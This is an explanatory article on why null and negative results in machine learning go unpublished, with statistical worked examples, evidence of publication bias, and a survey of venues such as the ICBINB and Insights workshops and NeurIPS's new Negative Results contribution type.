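# Publishing null results in machine learning: venues, reviewers and incentives

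## What a null result is and why most go unpublished

A null result is an experimental result that does not show the effect the researchers were looking for. Null results are common in machine learning because the field advances largely by trial and error. Researchers change a model or the way they train it, then compare its score on a shared test, called a benchmark, with that of an existing method, called the baseline. When the new method does better, they write a paper and submit it to a peer-reviewed conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. When it doesn't, they often move on, and nobody outside the group learns that they tried it.

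Researchers in most sciences write up positive results more often than null ones, and journals and conferences accept positive results more often. This tendency is called publication bias. The finished studies it leaves unpublished, most with null results, are known as the "file drawer", a term from a 1979 article by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal.

Projects meant to make AI systems safer have the same problem. These include work on alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation. Suppose a team spends four months on a way of detecting when a language model is lying, and it does no better than a simple existing method. Reading about the failure would save another team with the same idea four months, but the first team gets very little for writing it up.

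### Two kinds of negative result

The term "negative result" covers null results and also evidence that a method or belief fails where people expected it to hold. In an ICML position paper, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that the field should publish more negative results. Their definition starts from what they call the usual null hypothesis of empirical machine learning, that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A result that rejects this hypothesis is positive, and one that fails to reject it is negative.

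Karl and colleagues then divide negative results into two kinds. A novel-method negative result is a new method that does not beat existing ones. Published examples are hard to find. The closest example they give is the 2018 paper by Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi on YOLOv3, a program that finds objects in images, which includes a short section on modifications that did not help. But that paper also presented a method that worked, and Karl and colleagues acknowledge that the failed modifications were small and the analysis of them thin.

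An existing-method negative result shows that an accepted method or claim holds up less well than people believed. The classic case is a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and the signal can shrink at each one. If every step multiplies it by 0.9, about half of one percent is left after fifty steps, and the network can hardly learn from anything that far back. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. Three years later Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, which they designed to get round it. Adversarial examples are another case. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and co-authors reported that tiny changes can make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, and a research community has since formed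 around the problem.

According to Karl and colleagues, null results about existing methods "arguably" have a better standing in the field than those about new methods, and so are published more often. They give no count, so this is an informed impression. It is plausible, because an existing method, unlike a new one, already has users who want to know where it fails.

The two kinds also differ logically, which the usual null hypothesis obscures. Szegedy and his co-authors looked for a failure, and one altered image that the network misclassified was enough to show that such images exist. In statistical terms, theirs was a positive finding about a bad property. A team whose new method fails to beat the baseline can only report that the method did not work as they built it. A sceptical reviewer can always blame a bug, the choice of test problem, or poorly tuned hyperparameters (settings, such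 as the learning rate, that researchers fix before training).

Karl and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that it applies to positive results too, since a tiny improvement may also come from one lucky setting or hand-picked datasets. This is a fair point about any single comparison but a weaker general defence, because one honest success shows that a method can work, while one failure doesn't rule out the settings the team did not try. It therefore takes more experiments to show convincingly that a new method fails than to show that it works. Karl and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their suggested criteria for reviewers, under which negative results for novel methods should be surprising and authors should explain why the method failed, or at least offer an intuition and some open questions.

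Karl and colleagues argue that conferences ask for significance, novelty and relevance, which are hard to judge, so reviewers use higher benchmark scores as an easy substitute. Researchers respond by avoiding risky ideas, and groups with the most computing power get an advantage that has little to do with the quality of their ideas. Several groups may also repeat the same failure because none of them can see the others' results. These repeated failures leave no published record, unlike parallel successes such as GoogLeNet and VGG, two image-recognition networks that separate teams developed at the same time. Karl and colleagues do not want negative results to become the majority of papers, and they accept that the average paper with a performance gain probably has more impact than the average paper without one. They do not estimate how much time the repeated failures waste.

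### Finding no effect and showing that there is none

A null result can mean that an effect is absent or too small to matter, or that the experiment was too noisy to detect a real effect. To tell which, researchers need the measured gain, the smallest gain worth having, and the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured gain would be from the true gain if they repeated the experiment on fresh data.

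Suppose a new training method raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and a gain of 1 point would be useful. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gain. If the standard error is 0.3, the interval is about -0.4 to 0.8. It includes zero, so the result is null, but it excludes 1, so a useful gain is very unlikely and a reader can sensibly drop the idea. If the standard error is 1.0, the interval is about -1.8 to 2.2. This result is also null, but the method might still add 2 points, so a reader has learned almost nothing about whether it is useful.

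The two cases differ mainly in the size of the test. When two models take the same test, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(p/n), where n is the number of test items and p is the share of items that only one of them gets right. If p is 10%, a test of 1,000 images gives a standard error of 1.0 point, and reducing it to 0.3 points takes about 11,000 images. Randomness in training adds further uncertainty.

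*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 edition of MICCAI, the main conference on medical image computing. Among the image classification papers, the median gain over the next-best method was 1 percentage point of accuracy, and those with a separate test set used a median of 500 images. In the paper's simulations, substantiating a gain of that size took at least 4,000 test images. A failed experiment on 500 images can't rule out a gain of that size either.

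A three-part classification by Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, a preprint (a paper posted publicly before, or without, peer review), fits these cases fairly well:

- Type A is a methodological failure. The researchers used the wrong statistical test, took too small a sample, or did not control for a known confounder. The noisy experiment above belongs here.
- Type B is a substantive null result, in which a sound experiment came out negative. Lee's example is a clinical trial with enough patients to detect an effect that finds none. The experiment with a standard error of 0.3 comes close.
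- Type C is ambiguous, because nobody can tell whether the effect is absent or the execution was poor.

Lee thinks Type B results are almost always worth publishing, and Type A results only when the mistake is common enough that a warning would save others from it. He gives no such rule for Type C, even though a new method that fails after modest tuning tends to be Type C. A large test set makes the measurement precise, but the implementation is still in doubt. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues had already noted in *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) that if poor implementation caused the failure, the idea might prove influential once someone builds it properly. Lee calls his scheme preliminary and untested. He also argues that language models have made old failures easy to search, but he does not want a flood of careless failure reports, which he thinks could be worse than the current lack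 of reports.

### The file drawer, worked through

Suppose forty research groups independently try the same method, and its true gain over the baseline is zero. Each group uses a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate, so on average two of them will see a gain that is only noise and write papers about it. The other thirty-eight conclude that the idea did not work and start on something else.

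Although no group has lied or made a mistake, a newcomer who searches the literature now finds two independent papers that report a gain and none that reports a failure. If those had been the only two attempts, the chance of noise producing both would be 1 in 400, so the newcomer is reasonable to believe them.

The two papers also overstate the gain. If each group's measurement has a standard error of 1 point, a group must measure a gain of at least 1.64 points to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the groups that pass by luck measure about 2.1 points on average. The published results then make a worthless method appear to give twice the gain that would have been useful. If all forty groups had published, anyone could have pooled their results, which would cut the standard error from 1.0 to about 0.16 and almost certainly rule out a useful gain. No group could have shown that alone.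 This is a reason to publish even noisy null results, in some form that takes little effort, though each is close to worthless by itself.

The same selection can happen inside one organisation. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model there before release and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, the best measured score would be about two standard errors above their true level.

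### How many null results disappear

Unpublished studies are hard to count. The best count comes from social science, so it applies to machine learning only by analogy. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, *Science*, 2014) used the records of Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a US programme that pays to run survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Researchers propose the experiments, and reviewers pick the best proposals. The programme's archive lists every experiment, including those that never led to a publication.

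Franco and colleagues traced what became of 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, searching for papers and writing to the researchers when they found none. About 41% of the experiments had strong results, meaning that the statistical tests supported all or most of the hypotheses. Another 37% had mixed results and 22% had null results. Roughly 60% of the strong results were published, compared with 20% of the null results. The researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results.

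Most of the unpublished null results were never written up. Strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null ones to become a manuscript. Among the studies that were written up, Franco and colleagues found no significant relation between the type of result and publication. Their rounded figures imply that about 57% of the written-up null results were published, against about 63% of the strong ones.

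The quality of the experiments does not explain the gap. All of them had passed review, and the programme required samples large enough to detect the expected effects, so most of these null results were probably closer to Lee's Type B than to his Type A. Of the researchers who had dropped a null result, 26 explained why in some detail. Fifteen believed that null results had no chance of publication, even when they found the result interesting themselves. Nine had prioritised other work over the write-up. The other two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

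Reviewers may still share responsibility for this loss, even though the figures show that it happens before submission. Fifteen of those 26 researchers gave up because they expected rejection, and the minority of null results that did get written up may well have been the most publishable ones.

The closest equivalent in machine learning covers one subfield and starts from published articles. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed the use of neural networks to solve the equations that describe fluids such as air and water. Standard numerical programs already solve these equations, and researchers hope that neural networks will be faster. McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article up to April 2023 that compared the two on speed, and found 82. Researchers claimed that the neural network did better in 76 of them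 (93%), and reported that it did worse in four and that the outcome was similar or mixed in two.

McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the 76 comparisons were fair. A standard program can run faster if it is less accurate, so a fair comparison holds either accuracy or running time equal. It must also use an efficient standard program. By these two rules, 60 of the 76 papers (79%) had beaten a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the results against stronger baselines, and the standard program beat the neural network in seven. One claimed thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold. Another method, reported as twelve times faster, was between 35 and 500 times slower.

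A null result can disappear even when the paper is published, because a weak enough baseline turns it into a positive one. Authors can also leave out an unfavorable comparison. McGreivy and Hakim tested for this with a second group of 60 randomly sampled papers on physics-informed neural networks, a technique that specialists know to be slower than standard programs on this type of problem. If authors reported speed regardless of the outcome, both groups should mention it about equally often. Speed against standard programs appears in the abstracts of 80% of the winning papers and 8% of the second group, and only 12% of the second group mention it anywhere. In a wider random sample of the literature, 232 abstracts described experimental results as positive or negative. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative results.

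McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of underreporting, not proof, and they limit their finding to this type of problem. The comparison between the two groups also depends on their judgement that the second group's authors knew their own method was slower. Still, a gap between 80% and 8% is hard to explain innocently.

More recent work suggests that the tilt is not limited to fluids. Christodoulou and colleagues found that more than 80% of the MICCAI papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers (which outline organs or tumours in an image) had tested for statistical significance. They estimated the chance that each paper's winning method was not really better than the runner-up. That chance was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25% respectively.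 They did not have the original data, so they estimated from other datasets how much competing models tend to agree. Varying that estimate within a plausible range did not change the overall findings.

In *Position*, another ICML position paper, Oh (2026) found that the share of abstracts using the phrase "state-of-the-art" at major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025 frequently exceeded 30%. He also compared the top 20 models on ten public benchmarks pair by pair. For each pair, he checked whether the leading model's advantage was more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks, whether it won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it would keep its lead if a fifth of the tasks were dropped. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one of these tests. A lead that fails is fragile, but it may still be real.

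Neither Oh nor Christodoulou and colleagues counted the papers that nobody wrote. Counting them would require a full list of experiments that researchers started, which Franco and colleagues had but machine learning lacks. The figure of 65% also doesn't carry over directly. The survey researchers had gone through a competitive application to get their data, and Franco and colleagues think this gave them more reason than most to publish. Many machine learning experiments take an afternoon and a modest amount of computing, and researchers drop them long before they become finished studies. The share that goes unwritten is probably higher in machine learning, but that is a guess.

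### Where a null result gets lost

In *Reproducibility*, a paper from an ICML workshop on AI governance, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) observe that AI researchers seldom publish negative results. They list the usual reasons from other sciences: rejection, time taken from other work, few citations, and funders who prefer positive results. These reasons apply at different stages, and any one of them can keep a null result from being published.

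1. The author decides whether to write it up. The reward is small and the next project is waiting. Survey evidence from all disciplines points the same way: in *What 11,000 researchers said about null results*, Springer Nature, which ran its survey at the end of 2024, reports a stark mismatch between the value researchers place on seeing other people's null results and what gets shared.
2. The venue decides what it will consider. A conference, workshop or journal can invite negative results, tolerate them, or set criteria that few of them can meet. Karl and colleagues point out that a single workshop a year for the whole of machine learning would give most authors no realistic chance.
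3. The reviewer decides whether the paper is good enough. Besides any fair doubts about tuning and sample size, a reviewer may apply a null result penalty, a drop in a study's rating caused only by its result being null.
4. The employer or funder decides whether the researcher may publish, and whether the paper will count for anything afterwards. McGreivy and Hakim note that academic careers and well-paid industry jobs in their field depend on the presumption that machine learning will be useful, which a run of negative results would weaken.

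It is hard to say how much each stage contributes, because authors anticipate the later ones. Gencoglu and colleagues argued in 2019 that a machine learning researcher who never submits a null result may be responding to what editors have preferred in the past. Franco and colleagues argued from their own data that, because so few null results reach a reviewer, reforms of reviewing will not be enough unless authors also get some reason to write the results up. They suggested high-status outlets for such studies or penalties for grant-holders who leave funded work unwritten.

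## Workshops for negative results

Workshops are probably the easiest peer-reviewed outlet for a null result in machine learning. A workshop is a meeting, usually one day long, that runs alongside a large conference. It has its own organisers, reviewers and theme, and it usually accepts shorter and less finished papers than the conference does.

Two workshop series exist specifically for negative results. *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (ICBINB) began at NeurIPS in 2020 and most recently met at ICLR in April 2026. *Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (natural language processing) also began in 2020, and its seventh edition takes place in Budapest in late October 2026, alongside the EMNLP conference. Earlier attempts include a 2017 workshop on negative results in computer vision and an online journal that is now dormant.

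### What ICBINB asks for

For the 2026 edition, the organisers of ICBINB wanted papers of up to four pages, not counting references, with four parts:

1. Problem. Authors state the task and setting, their assumptions, the measure they wanted to improve and the improvement they hoped for.
2. Proposed solution. Authors describe a solution from earlier literature, how it should work and under what conditions.
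3. Observed outcome. Authors report what failed to improve and by how much, with error bars, the computing budget, and details of the data and random seeds (the numbers that fix the randomness in a training run).
4. Reason for failure. Authors investigate why the solution did not work as earlier papers had led them to expect, and ideally find the answer. They support this with diagnostic experiments and end with the conditions under which the solution fails.

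Suppose the lie detector from the previous section, which did no better than a simple existing method, was a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and that the idea came from an earlier paper. For the first three parts, the team mostly needs to write down what it already has. It wanted a gain of 5 percentage points over the simple method and measured 0.5, with a standard error of 1. The confidence interval, about -1.5 to 2.5, excludes the gain it wanted. Because the organisers ask for both the target and the error bars, readers can distinguish this result from one that was too noisy to rule out that gain.

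The fourth part requires new experiments. The classifier may have learned to recognise the topics the model tended to lie about, rather than the lies themselves. To find out, the team would have to collect lies on new topics and run the classifier on them, which could take weeks on a project they have already given up.

Authors can instead submit a "tiny paper" of up to two pages. It need not contain all four parts, but it should at least describe a challenge with language models and a negative outcome. This suits an abandoned project much better. However, the ICBINB reviewer guidelines set the same criteria for both lengths, and reviewers must assess how thoroughly the authors investigated the failure. A two-page paper with no diagnosis may still score badly on that criterion.

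### Review and publication at ICBINB

The 2026 submission deadline was 31 January, reviewers had about three weeks, and decisions were due by 1 March. Review was double-blind. Reviewers judged scientific rigour, the novelty and significance of the insights, clarity, and fit with the theme. None of these criteria depends on beating a baseline, which Karl and colleagues think reviewers at the main conferences rely on as a shortcut.

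Reviewers also nominate papers for two prizes. The Entropic Award goes to the most surprising failure, and the Didactic Award goes to the best-explained paper. People are more likely to be surprised when a well-known method fails than when one they have never heard of does, so a team whose own idea failed has a better chance at the Didactic Award.

Authors may add an appendix of any length, but reviewers don't have to read it, so the problem, solution, results and diagnosis must all fit into four pages.

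The emailed announcement ICBINB's *[CFP] ICLR 2026 Workshop* lets authors choose whether their paper will be archival. Archival papers appear in formal proceedings, which usually bars the authors from publishing the same paper elsewhere. The non-archival option is meant for preliminary findings that will later go through full review at another venue. It suits a team that wants reactions to a puzzling failure before deciding whether to spend more time on it.

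### What Insights accepts

The organisers of the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP do not prescribe the parts of a paper. Their 2026 call has a list of thirteen contributions, any one of which would make a successful submission. They fall roughly into five groups:

- A technique that many practitioners would reasonably try but that does not work, preferably with an explanation. Theoretical arguments that a technique should fail belong here too, as do techniques that succeed only in one language or language family.
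- Evidence against an earlier claim. This could be an ablation study (which removes parts of a system one at a time) showing that a component contributes something different from what its inventors reported, or a dataset on which an earlier approach breaks down. It could also be a result that changes with the hardware or the random starting point, or a trivial baseline that does suspiciously well.
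- Faults in shared tools and reporting, such as data pipelines, evaluation metrics, the use of a language model as a judge, and under-reported training details, including contamination of test data.
- Systems that break a policy they should follow, and unforeseen consequences in systems of agents.
- Preliminary results of an unusual approach that are valuable to the community.

Safety projects most obviously fit the fourth group. For example, developers could report that a model trained to refuse certain requests still complies with them. The first and last groups can include a team's own failed method, since neither requires the method to come from earlier literature.

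Insights papers are also limited to four pages, with one more page after acceptance to respond to reviewers' comments. Accepted papers are archival because they appear in the proceedings. The only non-archival option is a one- or two-page abstract of work already published elsewhere. A team that hopes to turn its null result into a longer paper is therefore better off with ICBINB.

Insights makes more allowance for papers that have been reviewed elsewhere. Authors could submit directly by 1 June 2026, or by 25 June if they already had reviews from ACL Rolling Review, a shared service that reviews NLP papers before the authors pick a venue. If another venue had rejected the paper, they could also submit the old reviews and their response. The new reviewers do not see these, but the organisers can take into account that the authors have already revised the paper. This is particularly useful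 for null results, because an author whose null result has been rejected once has good reason to expect another rejection.

In 2026 the organisers are also inviting authors with accepted papers to name the work that reported the original positive result, so that they can hold joint discussion sessions, presumably with the original researchers. Those researchers are most likely to notice a wrong setting or a missing step, so a negative result that survives the discussion is more credible. This helps only with negative results about existing methods, because when a new method fails there is no original positive result to discuss.

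### How ICBINB's calls changed

The first *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!* (ICBINB) workshop, in 2020, was for beautiful ideas that didn't work, even after the researcher had checked the code and the derivations. Its website invited researchers, at that point only from probabilistic machine learning, to explain why their idea should work and to guess why it doesn't.

The ICBINB call for that year had two tracks, one for unexpected failures of new approaches and one for problems with widespread practices, which match the two kinds of negative result almost exactly. Authors had eight pages. Explaining the failure was preferred but not required, as long as authors showed why the result was of interest. Reviewers also assessed "vulnerability and honesty in discussion", particularly when the submission came from the original author, so the organisers plainly expected people to write about the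 failure of their own methods.

*I (Still) Can't Believe It's Not Better! Workshop* (ICBINB, 2021) opened the series to all of machine learning and welcomed elegant ideas that did not work yet. Its submission rules invited "stuck" papers, provided that their authors argued that the idea was interesting, described their analysis rigorously and criticised their own work. The page limit fell to four pages.

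In 2022 the organisers turned to falsification. Authors had to state a hypothesis about deep learning, drawn from first principles or from earlier work, and then show by experiment that it was false. The programme, NeurIPS's *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Better*, contains both kinds of result:

- Rebecca Saul presented a neural version of a method that compares very long sequences by how they compress. It worked as a proof of concept but could not meaningfully beat a standard long short-term memory network. This is a novel-method negative result, and a useful one, because the authors also drew attention to poorly tuned baselines in newer research areas.
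- Sheheryar Zaidi presented a test of re-initialisation, which resets a network during training and which earlier work had found helpful. He and his co-authors trained over 15,000 models. Re-initialisation helped when they used no other protection against overfitting, but added little or nothing when they combined it with other carefully tuned techniques. This is an existing-method negative result.

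The two may take very different amounts of effort. Most teams can't train 15,000 models to show that something is not worth doing, and without a study on that scale, others can reply to a null result about a popular technique by saying the team tuned it badly.

By 2025 the theme of the ICBINB workshop was challenges in applied deep learning, and in 2026 it was where large language models need to improve. The organisers still invited unsuccessful attempts to fix a limitation of language models in 2026. But the four required parts of a submission include a solution from prior literature and an investigation of why it disappointed, so a team that invented its own method has no prior claim to test. The 2026 call also no longer includes the criterion about vulnerability and honesty.

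I don't think this rules out an author whose own method failed. Few methods are entirely new, and most can fairly be described as extensions of published work. The lie-detection team could write about the earlier paper's idea and present their own changes as attempts to make it work, or they could submit a tiny paper. But the default submission in 2020 was "my idea failed", and in 2026 it is closer to "this published idea fails on language models, and here is why". Authors now also have half the space and are expected to explain more. A null result on anything other than language models has no obvious place in the 2026 edition.

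### How many papers the workshops take

Both series are small. ICBINB (2020) lists 34 accepted papers for the first ICBINB edition, 16 of which went into the archival volume, PMLR's *"I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" at NeurIPS Workshops* (2020). The archival volumes for 2021 and 2025, PMLR's *I (Still) Can't Believe It's Not Better! Workshop at NeurIPS 2021* (2021) and *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2025), have 14 papers each. For 2026, the conference's page, ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2026), lists 36 papers.

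The ACL Anthology, the standard archive of NLP papers, lists 19 items for the *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* in 2020, 21 in 2021, 26 in 2022, 15 in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 17 in 2025. These totals appear to include each volume's front matter, because the 2025 volume has 16 papers. There is no upward trend, although the field has grown a lot over the same period.

Submission counts are harder to find, but *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the ICBINB 2025 workshop reviewed 43 papers and accepted 70%, or about 30. The main ICLR conference accepted 32% that year.

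The 2025 workshop received only 43 submissions and turned away about 13. It should have received far more if many authors were competing for places, so these numbers weaken the argument by Karl and colleagues that one workshop a year would give most authors no realistic chance. The shortage of papers fits the finding by Franco and colleagues that most null results in social science were never submitted. The narrow theme and the distance to Singapore may have kept some authors away, and others may not have known about the workshop. Still, more workshops like this one would probably not bring in many more null results unless authors had a stronger reason to write them up.

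### What accepted papers look like

*The Sixth Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (2025) gives a fair idea of what reviewers accept. Going by the abstracts, five of its 16 papers report that their own proposed method fell short. Karl and colleagues had trouble finding published examples of this kind, but this small volume contains five. At least two other papers describe a new method that worked, so not every paper in the volume reports a negative result.

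*Corrective In-Context Learning* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports a clear negative result for a new method. In-context learning means teaching a language model a task by putting a few labelled examples in the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense added the model's own earlier mistakes to the prompt, each with its correction, expecting it to classify texts more accurately. It consistently did worse than with ordinary examples, and its performance fell further as the share of corrections rose.

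That last finding makes the paper more persuasive. A steady decline as the dose of corrections increases suggests that the corrections caused it, whereas a sceptic could blame a simple failure to help on one unlucky setting. A flaw in how the authors worded the corrections could still be responsible, and their explanation, that the corrections confuse the model about the task, is an interpretation of the pattern.

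Suzuki, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) studied knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. In one variant, the small model also imitates the large model's intermediate layers. That normally requires an extra component to match the layers' sizes, which developers discard after training, and the authors suspected that this made the learning less effective. They designed a replacement, but it did not outperform existing methods. They also made a broader finding, contrary to earlier studies, that the conventional variant did not beat plain distillation either.

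The paper contains both kinds of negative result, and the second helps to explain the first, because there may have been little benefit for the new component to recover. This is a good approach for a team whose own method has failed. Checking whether the method it built on works at all takes some extra experiments, but it can turn the failure into a result that matters to everyone who uses the older method.

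Two papers come close to safety work. One of them, *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025), tested common measures of whether a language model treats groups of people unequally. An allocational harm occurs when a group unfairly loses out on a resource or opportunity, such as a job interview. Across ten models and two allocation tasks, measures based on average performance gaps or on the distance between score distributions did not reliably reflect the disparities in who got what.

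A made-up example shows how this can happen with averages. Suppose a model scores 100 job applicants, 50 from each of two groups, and the top five get interviews. Both groups average 50 points, so a measure that compares averages finds no bias. But the standard deviation is 20 in one group and 10 in the other. If the scores follow a bell curve, nearly all five interviews go to the first group, because it has more very high scores. The paper reports a negative result about an existing method, which matters in practice because a developer who picks a model by its bias score may pick the wrong one.

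The other, *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (2025), is about the interpretability of language models that justify their answers by comparison with stored examples. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues showed that these explanations do not accurately reflect how the model reaches its answer, and they located two points in the design where the mismatch can arise. They then proposed a repair, which they report works without loss of performance. A paper that uses a negative finding to motivate a repair could probably go to an ordinary venue too.

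A fifth paper reports a null result that is good news. Developers increasingly train language models on text written by other models, and the researchers expected this to reinforce the shortcuts that models already use. They trained a model with seven billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on sentences designed to catch those shortcuts. Synthetic training data did not necessarily reduce the model's use of the shortcut, but did not increase it either. The size of the test matters even more than usual for a result like this. If a feared harm doesn't appear on a noisy test, people may wrongly conclude that a practice is safe, which is worse than abandoning a useful idea because a new method failed on such a test.

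ICBINB also accepts safety papers. Its 2025 archival volume includes a study by Francisco Eiras and co-authors on the robustness of safety judges, which are language models that rate whether another model's output is harmful.

### A machine-written null result

One paper that reviewers rated well at ICBINB 2025 had no human author. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes the experiment, which the Tokyo company ran with the consent of ICLR and the workshop's organisers. Its system, The AI Scientist-v2, proposed hypotheses, wrote and ran the code, analysed the results and wrote the papers. People gave it a broad topic and chose three of its papers to submit. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones.

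Two of the three papers fell short. The third scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. It tested a new form of regularisation, an adjustment to training that should help a network cope with new data. The system was trying to improve how networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and it reported that the method did not work. This is a novel-method negative result in Karl and colleagues' terms.

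Sakana AI had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that passed review, because researchers have not settled whether machine-written papers belong in the same venues as human ones. It withdrew this one before the organisers made a final decision, so the workshop never formally accepted it. Lu and colleagues, who include the Sakana AI team, later reported that the organisers thought they would very likely have accepted it.

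The team also reviewed all three papers as if for the main conference and concluded that none was good enough. They found embarrassing citation errors, including one where the system credited a long short-term memory network to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

One success in three hand-picked attempts is weak evidence of how often such a system would pass. It does suggest that writing up a null result is becoming less work. Lack of time is a common reason for not publishing a failed experiment, and a system that can draft four competent pages from a set of logs would save some of that time. Researchers would still have to do the harder work of finding out why the method failed.

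Write-ups that take little effort to produce could also overwhelm small workshops. After talking to the organisers, Sakana AI submitted only three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers. If forty other groups had each sent three, the number of submissions would have almost quadrupled. Lee worries about this kind of flood of careless failure reports.

Machine-run experiments raise another problem, which is worse for null results than for positive ones. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations and a lack of methodological rigour among their system's common failings. If a method fails because the system coded it wrongly, the result is not evidence about the idea, and a reviewer with four pages and no duty to read the appendix is unlikely to notice. In 2026 the ICBINB organisers required authors to disclose how they had used language models, in a paragraph outside the page limit,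 but did not require them to share their code, although reproducibility was one of the criteria.

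## Main conferences and journals

Until 2026, reviewers for the main track of NeurIPS judged a negative result by the same instructions as a new method. For the 2026 conference, the organisers asked authors to choose one of five contribution types:

- General covers most submissions.
- Theory is for papers that mainly offer analysis and proofs.
- Use-Inspired is for work shaped by the needs of a real application.
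- Concept & Feasibility is for a highly novel idea that is too large to validate in one paper.
- Negative Results is for papers whose main contribution is to understand a negative result.

The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines tell reviewers to assess each paper under the type its authors chose. Reviewers fill in the same form for every type but interpret its criteria differently. Neither authors nor reviewers can change the type after submission, and the organisers reject papers submitted under two types without review. A team with a negative result therefore has to guess before submitting which type will lead reviewers to judge it most favourably.

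### What NeurIPS reviewers look for

The form has four criteria. On clarity, reviewers treat a negative result like any other paper. The other three are stricter.

1. Quality. The paper must be technically sound, and it must do more than report that an experiment did not turn out as the authors hoped. Authors need a deeper analysis, which can consist of informed conjectures tested by careful experiments, of rigorous proofs, or of both.
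2. Significance. The bar is explicitly high. The result should change how researchers approach an important question, or show that they should be approaching it differently. A negative result about something few people need or want does not qualify.
3. Originality. This bar is also high. The result must be surprising, in the sense that it contradicts something people commonly believe.

Authors do not have to offer a remedy, and can leave that to later work.

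NeurIPS illustrates the originality criterion with the fact that a linear classifier cannot separate two classes whose boundary is not linear. For example, no straight line can separate points inside a circle from points outside it. Even if authors proved this rigorously, explained it clearly and argued that it matters a lot, reviewers should still mark it down because readers already know it or would not be surprised by it.

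The quality criterion resembles the diagnosis that the ICBINB workshop requires. The demand for surprise is harder to meet, because an author can't make a result more surprising by doing more work. Surprise also depends on the reader. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) acknowledges that growth has brought in less experienced reviewers and that some are not qualified for the topics they receive. A reviewer who doesn't know what specialists believe can't tell whether a result contradicts it. A reviewer who has just read a convincing explanation of a failure may also feel that the failure was obvious all along. Authors can partly protect themselves by quoting earlier papers that state the belief their result contradicts.

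Venues that demand surprising results have good reason to demand deeper analysis too, because surprising results are more often wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 popular beliefs, of which 100 are false. Their experiments expose a false belief 80% of the time and wrongly appear to refute a true one 5% of the time. They will report 80 real failures and 45 spurious ones, so 36% of the surprising negative results will be mistakes. If half of the beliefs were false, refuting one would be less surprising, and the same experiments would produce 400 real failures and 25 spurious ones, so only 6% would be mistakes. A paper that also explains the failure and tests the explanation gives reviewers a second way to catch an error.

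### The two model papers

When it announced the types, NeurIPS (2026) named two older papers that would have suited the Negative Results type.

One is a 2017 paper by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors on risk scores, such as an estimate of the chance that a defendant will commit another crime. They considered three conditions that a fair score might be expected to meet:

- Calibration. Of the people with a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, whichever group they belong to.
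- Balance among reoffenders. People who go on to reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance among the rest. People who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

Each of the three conditions sounds reasonable. Critics and defenders of a risk score used in American courts were relying on different ones at the time. Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that no score can meet all three unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

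Let μ be the share of a group that reoffends, y the average score of its reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. The group's overall average score is then μy + (1 − μ)x, and calibration makes this equal to μ. Rearranging gives x/(1 − y) = μ/(1 − μ). If both groups have the same x and the same y, they must therefore have the same μ. The only exception is a perfect score, with x = 0 and y = 1.

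Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend. If, in both groups, reoffenders have an average score of 0.8 and everyone else averages 0.2, group A's overall average is 0.5, as calibration requires. Group B's is 0.32, but calibration requires 0.2.

The other model paper, by Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors (2016), is about why neural networks do well on data they have not seen. The usual explanation for older methods was that a model generalises because it is too limited to memorise its training data, or because regularisation constrains it. Zhang and his co-authors replaced the labels of training images with random ones, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck". Standard networks still learned the training labels perfectly, although the labels contained no pattern to generalise from. With real labels, the same networks generalised well even without added regularisation.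 Neither limited capacity nor regularisation could therefore explain why they generalised.

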